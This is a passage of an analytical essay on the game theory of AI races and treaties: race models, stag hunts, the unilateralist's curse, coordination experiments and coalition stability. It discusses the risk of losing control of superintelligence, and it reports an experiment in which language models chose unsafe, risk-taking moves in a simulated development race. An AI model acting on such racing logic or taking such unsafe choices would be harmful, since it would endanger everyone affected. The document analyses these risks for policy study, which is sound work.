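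Much of this depends on a defector keeping its 5 after a disaster. If the disaster would wipe out the gain as well, a state joining k other defectors expects to gain only 4.5 × 0.9^k, which is always less than the 10 × 0.9^k it expects to lose. If the risks are independent, there is then no tipping point, and every state keeps the limit whatever the others do. A government that expects years of profit before anything goes wrong therefore has more reason to break the limit than one that expects disaster soon.

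### Racing for a prize

In the ten-state example, defectors harm the others only by risking a disaster. In an AI race, a rival's success could be harmful too, because the winner might dominate everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of such a race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

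Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it were any more careful, the second team could win by taking more risk.

If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3, which would leave it with less than a 30% chance of success. It has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win, so it stops competing.

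Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With full enmity, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. With enmity at 0.5, the chances are 0% and 42%.

None of the teams in this model can decide not to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a choice closer to the one a limit presents. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each can proceed at a baseline pace or accelerate at the expense of safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both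 lose c. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half.

Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than the shared loss c, and a stag hunt if it is less. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the threshold is c = 16. Even if c is far above that, both countries accelerating remains an equilibrium, because the second country to accelerate adds nothing to c.

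Abraham and colleagues also model a race in which the countries invest repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the slower path brings greater benefits in the meantime. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also found that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

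### The argument that racing defeats itself

Abraham and colleagues treat the size of the prize and the size of the danger separately. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a bigger prize means a bigger danger. They respond to the view that the US must build superintelligence before China does, because the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. They accept that it would give this advantage, and assume that states understand the stakes and put their own survival first. They argue that under these conditions racing is extremely dangerous.

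The first danger is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack its rival's data centres, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, before the rival built superintelligence. The racing state would be safe from such an attack only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know how close it was, or thought they could win the race. In the last case, the race would be too close to leave time for caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

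The second danger is loss of control. Superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for other states to keep up, and that speed would also leave very little time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it.

Finally, even a system that obeyed its operators would give a few people enormous power within their own country. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory in the race would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

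"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if it expected the other to. It calls this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. The conclusion holds only if a state prefers mutual restraint even to racing against a rival that has stopped. The risks of war and loss of control could produce that preference, since both threaten the government making the decision. The risk of concentrated power is a weaker deterrent, because the people deciding may expect to hold that power themselves.

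### When racing is rational anyway

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a government that considers it very unlikely may still want to race. A simple model in an August 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shows how unlikely it would have to be. Let W be the gain from winning, D the harm from losing control of the system, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A state that builds it alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, so it prefers mutual restraint if

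q > W/(W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold probability of disaster is 10%. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 50%.

The post quotes and answers two advocates of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because a state could break out of it too easily, and falling months behind could mean being "permanently left behind." Hunter Ash, who rejects most AI safety concerns, argued this year that deterrence can't work as it does with nuclear weapons. A state can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but for people who fear AGI, building AGI is equivalent to firing the weapon. Ash also argued that a state couldn't retaliate if a rival built AGI in secret. He concluded that mutual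 restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

In the post's model, 50% is the right threshold only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, so fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Fear of losing does, however, make mutual restraint harder to reach in a stag hunt. Take q = 20%, D = 9 and W = 1, and suppose each side has an equal chance of winning if both race. If the loser of a race that ends safely loses 1, a state should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that the other will. If the loser loses 5, the state needs to be 71% confident. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But the confidence a state needs depends on what it would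 lose by holding back alone, and by their own account it could lose its independence.

A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that superintelligence might let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who valued victory that highly could rationally accept a considerable risk of disaster.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing makes sense. The US is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad whether China keeps control or not, so it builds. A treaty that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even if the US still saw a 10% chance of losing control of its own system.

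Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models why a state would race to deploy AGI even though a catastrophe would harm it too. In this model, two states are in a race that only one can win, and if one doesn't deploy AGI, the other will. Suppose the prize is worth 50, deployment costs 8, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The state that deploys first expects 40 − 200 − 8 = −168. The state that waits expects −200, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each state therefore tries to deploy first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

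The cost of catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. In this example, a state will deploy first whenever the prize is worth more than 10, but it can expect a net gain only if the prize is worth more than 260. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the threshold for a net gain to 510 and leaves the threshold for deploying first at 10. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region" and concludes that even a serious accident, short of a global catastrophe, would not stop the race.

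A state also has more reason to go first if it thinks its rival is less competent. If a government thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%, going first reduces its expected catastrophic losses by 100. The worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger this reason to hurry. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Tan notes that Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have all justified their work partly by the need for more responsible developers at the frontier.

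Tan's result assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless, as in the ten-state example when nine states have defected and the last must decide. Abraham and colleagues consider an earlier moment, when both countries can still choose restraint, and find that restraint is an equilibrium if the shared loss is high enough. The two models are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that a limit is much easier to keep than to restore. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, since neither state would gain by going first if the second received half.

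### How people behaved in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to this kind of pressure. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants were paired as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

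Players also earned a few points in every round. If both played safe, they got 1 each, and if both played unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. An unsafe choice therefore earned more points in each round, whatever the other player did. But each unsafe choice increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. For someone who always played unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

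Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose safe would average 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe would average 68 points times their chance of avoiding a setback, so they would do worse than the safe pair once the maximum risk exceeded about 13%. If players had to make the same choice every round, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma at maximum risks between about 13% and 51%, a stag hunt between about 51% and 92%, and a harmony game above that. The groups at 60% and 90% would then both be in a stag hunt, while the group at 10% would do slightly better if everyone played unsafe. But players could change their choice between rounds, and someone who played unsafe once and safe from then on could beat an always-safe opponent by half a step at very little risk.

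People facing a 90% risk played no more safely than people facing 60%, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction. From the second round on, both groups made unsafe choices 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the group facing 10%. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it also differed in makeup, with 69% of its members South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. A separate test of willingness to gamble didn't predict who would play unsafely either.

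The other player's previous choice was a much better predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen unsafely. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect, but the pattern is what one would expect in a stag hunt.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The pattern was reversed among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent.

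The experiment also differs from an AI catastrophe because an unsafe player could ruin only their own earnings, and a player who lost the race faced no setback. At a 90% risk, staying slightly behind could even be the best strategy, but no state could protect itself from a global catastrophe by coming second. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to a rival than of how they would treat a danger to everyone.

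### What decides which game it is

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the danger, the prize and the gap between rivals into one model. A leader and a laggard each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Four variables describe their situation:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much better it is to win a safe race than to lose one. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
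- **Cost of catastrophe (C):** how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for either state, compared with the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. They base the 15% on expert surveys. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so the 15% is best treated as an illustration.

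The model produces four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and only the laggard races. The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Rivals level (Δ = 0) | Clear leader (Δ = 0.2) |
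|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

The Subversion case is a small-scale example of the single-defector problem. If both states pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38%, and the laggard considers that gain worth a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The leader still does better to pause, because it would probably win anyway and racing would make its own victory dangerous. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, all of it due to the laggard. Both states consider a catastrophe equally bad, but the laggard has more to gain by risking one.

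The laggard in this example stops racing only once C exceeds about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of the cost are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. Such statements are evidence of concern, but weak evidence of how much a government would give up to avoid the danger. The absence of any binding cap in late 2026 suggests that the leading governments either put the cost fairly low or don't trust each other.

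Uncertainty can also encourage restraint. If σ doubles to 0.2 between evenly matched rivals, the cost at which each state pauses regardless of what the other does falls from about 8.9 to 2.2, because cutting corners gives each a less reliable advantage.

The model covers only two states, which choose once and agree about what they could lose. It also treats pausing as continuing carefully, so one state still wins in the end. Under a real ban neither would win, and the state that is behind might prefer that to losing a careful race.

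A leader that can't change its rival's view of the danger may still be able to reduce what the rival would lose by finishing second. With a gap of 0.2 and C at 3, the laggard stops racing if W falls from 1 to 0.7, meaning the loser of a safe race gets 30% of what the winner gets. A credible promise to share the benefits could therefore do as much to prevent defection as a new warning about the risks.

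## Does restraint get harder to keep as players are added?

A limit between two states holds if both keep it. Each added state is another that might break it, and small risks add up quickly. Suppose each player has a 99% chance of keeping a limit in any year, and a single breach undoes it. The table gives the chance that nobody breaks it.

| Players | Breaches independent | Half of each player's risk shared | Breaches overlap as little as possible |
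|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 77% | 50% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 0% |

If each player independently has a 1% chance of breaching a limit each year, a limit among 200 players will probably fail within a year. For it to have a 90% chance of lasting the year, each player would have to be 99.95% reliable. Adding years has the same effect as adding players, so at that 1% rate, ten players have only a 37% chance of keeping the limit for ten years.

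Correlation between players' decisions can make full compliance more or less likely. If half of each player's risk comes from an event that would make everyone abandon the limit together, such as a major war, full compliance is more likely than if the risks were independent. If all of the risk is shared, the chance of full compliance is 99% for any number of players, though a failure would then involve all of them. But if players tend to break the limit at different times, perhaps because defecting is most advantageous while the others comply, full compliance is less likely than under independence.

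The number of states also affects what each one should do. In the earlier ten-state example, a defector gained 5 and added a 10% chance of a disaster in which every state would lose 100. With seven states or fewer, each would keep the limit whatever the others did, because even the seventh defection adds 5.3 to the defector's expected loss, more than the 5 it gains. With eight or more, universal defection becomes an equilibrium, because a state does better by defecting if all the others defect.

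Each state also needs to trust the others more as the group grows. In a group of ten, a state defects if it thinks each of the others is more than 74% likely to defect. That threshold falls to 14% in a group of 50 and about 3.5% in a group of 200.

### The unilateralist's curse

Extra players can cause trouble even if none of them is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered N players who all want what is best for the world. Each can launch a project that would affect everyone, such as spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The project's true value is V, but nobody knows it. Each player forms an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one player goes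 ahead is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the project is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors in the players' estimates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single player would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one player goes ahead is 29% with two players, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten. It rises because the most optimistic player decides for everyone, even though the players' estimates are right on average.

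Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction. He at first decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

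The curse depends on players making different mistakes. If they all made the same error, the chance of a wrong launch would stay at 16% no matter how many players there were. Governments that rely on the same scientific advice probably share some errors but not all.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which players act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest three ways to do this:

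- **Share information.** Players pool their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may not produce agreement, and sharing can be dangerous if the information is itself the hazard.
- **Allow for the curse.** Each player asks what the project is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. If true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, each of two players should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1.
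- **Defer to the group.** Players keep their own opinions but follow a law, a custom or a majority vote. In the example with V = −1, a vote among five players would cut the chance of a wrong launch from 58% to 3%.

The second remedy needs no communication. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse affects only agents who take their own estimates at face value. But to use this remedy, a government would have to know roughly how many others could act, and believe that its own confidence might be a sign of error.

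Deferring to the law works within a country but can fail between countries. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone obeys national laws, the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to permit it. A vote among countries would solve this only if the losing countries accepted the result.

The main objection is that the same logic lets one cautious player veto something good. If a project is worth +1 and needs the consent of all five players, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly block it. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and treat it as the same problem with the sign reversed. Their examples include vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them. Similarly, one state that underestimated the value of a frontier AI limit could block it if it needed unanimous ratification. A majority vote makes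 it harder for one player either to start a bad project or to block a good one, and it would approve the good project in this example 97% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise the objection that, historically, dissidents acting alone have often done a great deal of good. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, treats this as a concession that history doesn't support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. A record of useful leaks and discoveries is weak evidence about a frontier AI project that might leave nobody able to correct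 a mistake.

### Large groups in the laboratory

The standard laboratory test of a weakest link is the minimum-effort game, in which players have no reason to hold back except doubt about the others. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran the best-known version in 1990 with undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991) describes the rules in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. In each round, every member of a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another player chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

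Within ten rounds, 72% of the players were choosing the lowest effort. They seem to have understood the game, because when the experimenters made effort free, 96% chose the highest level, 7, by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

Fixed pairs did much better under the same payoffs, and 90% of those players reached an effort level of 7 within seven rounds. When players changed partners every round, effort showed no clear trend, so fixed pairs did well partly because they had time to build trust.

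Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* pools results from several studies that used versions of this game. The table shows the groups' results in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
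| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The decline fits a simple calculation. As in the earlier three-state example, full effort is a better bet than the minimum only if there is more than a 50% chance that all the others will match it. A player in a pair therefore needs to be more than 50% confident in one person, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% confident in each of the other 14.

### Ways to restore cooperation

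Weber's own experiment tested whether a large group could succeed by starting small. Two people played first, and others joined on a schedule that everyone knew, until all 12 were playing. Newcomers in some sessions, but not others, had seen the lowest effort from every earlier round. No group that started with 12 people, and no group with uninformed newcomers, coordinated on a lowest effort above 1. Several groups with informed newcomers coordinated at higher levels, including the maximum of 7.

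*Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports another experiment, in which players could leave their groups and groups could merge. Most communities ended up with large, efficient groups, although the game's payoffs also gave larger groups an advantage.

Both methods protect a successful group from people outside it. While Weber's first two players were learning to trust each other, the other ten couldn't lower their earnings. A limit on frontier AI doesn't protect its members this way, because a capable state that hasn't joined can endanger them from the first day. Starting small therefore makes the most sense while only a few states are near the frontier and the rest can join before they catch up.

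Communication also helps, but a message from one person may not be enough. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) found that players reached the efficient outcome more easily when they could send non-binding messages before choosing. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) describes an earlier study in which a leader read out a prepared statement urging everyone to coordinate, which worked in pairs but not in groups of ten. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos found that having players commit themselves step by step while they talked worked better than several kinds of non-binding communication.

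How much players know about each other's costs also matters. In Barbieri and Malueg's model of a weakest-link good, each player knows only its own cost of contributing. One of their worked examples covers the case where costs lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.1, and a player with cost c has an ideal level of the good of 1 − c. The expected level in the best equilibrium is then 0.8 with two players, 0.5 with five and zero with ten. Each player holds back because someone else may have a high cost, and a larger group is more likely to include such a player.

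If the players reveal their exact costs first, the expected level is about 0.82 with two players, 0.64 with five and 0.47 with ten. They have good reason to be truthful, because the lowest contribution then rises to the level that the most reluctant player wants. Vaguer announcements are less reliable, because if players can say only whether their costs are likely to be low or high, everyone wants to say "low" to encourage the others to contribute more.

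Cartwright and colleagues' own experiment tested leadership by example in groups of four. One player, either a volunteer or someone picked at random, publicly chose an effort level before the other three. Average earnings per round were 0.69 without a leader, 0.74 with an assigned leader and 0.80 with a volunteer, compared with 1.30 for full cooperation. Groups of three without a leader averaged 0.87. By the last round, groups of four with a leader had almost caught up with the groups of three, so having a leader roughly made up for the extra player.

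When the leader chose 7, the other players chose about 5.5 on average, compared with 3.0 in groups of four without a leader. But leaders chose 7 only about a third of the time, and Cartwright and colleagues attribute the disappointing results mainly to the leaders. One state's restraint may encourage others, but that state has to accept the risk that they won't follow.

### Are students a good model for states?

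Students in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiments could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. A government deciding whether to restrain its AI industry has far more at stake, and it can consult experts, negotiate for months and watch what its rivals do. The standard experiment allows no discussion and treats all players alike, which probably makes failure more common than it would be among a few states with embassies and inspectors. Weber makes a similar point about firms, which often coordinate large numbers of people successfully.

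Other differences suggest that states would find cooperation harder. The students knew exactly how much each outcome paid, and after every round they learned the lowest effort anyone had chosen. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is and may not notice a breach. The students also gained nothing by choosing a low effort when everyone else chose 7, whereas a state that breaks an AI limit may gain money and military power. A failed round cost each student about a dollar at most, and they could then try again.

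The experiments are therefore good evidence that doubt about others grows with group size, and that shared history and credible commitments can reduce it. They provide little evidence for any particular maximum number of states, because six students failing to coordinate within five rounds doesn't mean that six nuclear powers would fail over ten years.

### Adding competitors to a race

More competitors can also make a race more dangerous. When all the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. That lead tends to shrink as more teams join. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected lead with n teams is 1/(n + 1).

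If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 1/(ne), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. An extra team makes each one less likely to win at its current level of safety, so each has less to lose by taking more risk. The table gives the chance of disaster with full enmity (e = 1).

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
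|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Extra teams may do no harm at first, however, if enmity is low and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With enmity at e = 0.2, every team takes full precautions as long as there are no more than five teams.

Adding teams can even reduce the danger if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 10 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because a larger field is more likely to include a team so capable that it can win without cutting corners. If teams could see each other's capabilities, however, going from two to five would raise the chance of disaster from about 10% to 22%.

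In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the two-player race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had used with people, then extended it to three, four and five players. They compared the models with people only in the two-player version. Over its first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

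Individual people also varied more than copies of the same model. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while all the Claude Opus 5 sequences fell into two of them. A model with the same average as people may therefore be a poor substitute for them, especially when the most reckless player decides the outcome, because an average is a poor guide to the extremes.

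For the larger races, Pham and colleagues used two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself. The table shows how often the models chose the unsafe option.

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as players were added. But as Pham and colleagues acknowledge, these figures can't isolate the effect of group size, because the payoffs changed with it. By their formula, if everyone played safe in a round, each player's payoff was 0.33 in a three-player race, zero in a four-player race and −0.2 in a five-player race. Each model also ran only ten races for each combination of group size and risk level.

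The instructions mattered much more than the number of rivals. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as willing to take large risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

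## When will many countries join a treaty without being forced?

In the games described so far, every player had to take part. A treaty adds an earlier choice, because a state can decline to sign it. Economists call the states that do sign a coalition, and they judge it by two tests that come from the study of price cartels:

- **Internal stability:** no member would gain by leaving.
- **External stability:** no outsider would gain by joining.

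A coalition that passes both tests is stable. Since no authority can hold a state in a treaty against its will, a self-enforcing treaty must pass at least the first. For a summation good such as cuts in greenhouse gases, the standard result is that only about three states will join, however many would benefit.

### The three-member result

Suppose there are N identical states. Each receives a benefit equal to the total effort of all of them, X, and pays half the square of its own effort, x:

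payoff = X − x²/2

For an outsider, one more unit of effort brings in 1 and costs about x, so it stops at 1. The members of a coalition choose the effort that is best for the coalition as a whole. A unit of effort brings 1 to each of the m members, so each of them goes on to m. Total effort is then m² + N − m, and a member earns

m²/2 + N − m

If a member leaves, it cuts its effort to 1, and the remaining members cut theirs to m − 1. The leaver earns

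(m − 1)² + N − m + 1/2

Staying is at least as good as leaving only if (m − 1)(m − 3) is zero or less, so no coalition larger than three is stable. The table shows the payoffs with ten states.

| Members | A member earns | A member that leaves earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A coalition of four breaks up because each member earns 14 but could earn 15.5 by leaving. In a coalition of three, a member earns the same whether it stays or leaves. If all ten states cooperated, each would earn 50, compared with 9.5 if none did. But a state that left the full coalition would save 49.5 in costs, while total effort would fall by only 18. The members of a large coalition work hard for each other, which makes the coalition valuable but also makes leaving it tempting.

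A coalition of three achieves about 12% of what ten states could gain by cooperating fully. With 100 states, it achieves about 0.1%.

In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) derives the same limit from a model of emissions with separate parameters for the harm from pollution and the cost of reducing it. In the model, neither parameter affects the size of the coalition, so a more serious problem doesn't attract more members. Greater harm leads members to cut emissions more, which raises the cost of membership and what a country loses by leaving in the same proportion.

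Three members are enough, however, if only three states matter. The full coalition barely passes the test when N = 3 and passes easily when N = 2. This part of the theory is therefore less discouraging for an agreement among the two or three states nearest the AI frontier than for one that needs fifty states.

### Larger coalitions with less to gain

In the example above, an outsider chooses 1 whatever the members do, so the members gain nothing by choosing first. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses a model in which moving first does help. Each extra unit of total effort is worth less than the last, so outsiders do less when members do more. Members choose their effort first, taking this reaction into account. If one member leaves, the others cut back, leaving the outsiders, who now include the former member, to fill part of the gap. This makes leaving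 less attractive, so the coalition can grow beyond three members.

How far it can grow depends on the cost of effort. In this model, each state's payoff is (aX − X²/2)/N − γx²/2, where a is the total effort at which benefits peak and γ measures how costly effort is. The table gives the results for ten states, with payoffs as a percentage of the highest possible benefit.

| Cost of effort (γ) | Stable coalition | Payoff with no treaty | Payoff with full cooperation |
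|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.89% | 99.90% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 72.5% | 90.9% |

In Barrett's model, all ten states join when effort burdens them so little that they would do nearly everything worthwhile without a treaty, but only three join when cooperation could raise payoffs by a quarter. Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing agreements can do little better than no cooperation. A second model in the same article, in which states deal with each other repeatedly, led to the same conclusion.

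*Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) discusses a simpler example from Barrett's work that shows the same pattern. Each state can do a fixed job at a cost of c, and every job done is worth 1 to every state. A coalition therefore acts only if it has at least c members. With ten states and a cost of 8.5, nine join, and each earns 0.5. With a cost of 1.5, only two join, although full cooperation would then earn each state 8.5. No member leaves the coalition of nine because the other eight would then find the job no longer worth doing, and the leaver would have nothing to free-ride on.

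### Why real treaties are larger

Actual treaties have many more members than these models predict. Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, put the average membership of an international environmental agreement at 25 countries, and more than three quarters have over five members. Economists have called this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements".

Some treaties may be large partly because they require little of their members. Suppose members give each other's interests only a fraction w of the weight they give their own. Harstad's review shows that a coalition is then stable with up to 1 + 2/w members. In the ten-state example, if w is 2/9, all ten states join and each makes an effort of 3 instead of 10. Each earns 25.5, about half of what full cooperation would bring but far more than the 11.5 or 15.5 that states earn when three members cooperate fully.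 Harstad sees this trade-off in the move from the Kyoto Protocol, under which 37 countries accepted binding emission cuts, to the Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined on terms it set for itself.

A modest treaty may be worth much less for AI than for emissions. Countries that make three tenths of the ideal effort to cut emissions still prevent some warming, but if they all cap AI capability well above the point where it becomes dangerous, they may not prevent any harm.

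Other explanations keep the treaty ambitious and change the assumptions about states that might leave it. In the basic model, a state that leaves expects all the other members to stay. A farsighted state would consider whether others would follow. In the ten-state example, a member of a coalition of five earns 17.5 and could earn 21.5 by leaving if the other four stayed together. But four is not a stable number, so one more would leave and the first leaver would end up with 15.5, which is why it stays. By the same reasoning, a coalition of eight is stable, because a departure would set off others until only five members were left. A coalition of ten is unstable, because it would shrink only to eight, and the first state to leave would earn 65.5 instead of 50. Harstad reports a similar sequence that begins 3, 5, 8, 13, 20.

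This argument assumes that a state that leaves can't return and that governments can predict when one departure would lead to others. A government that expected its partners to stay in the treaty would still leave.

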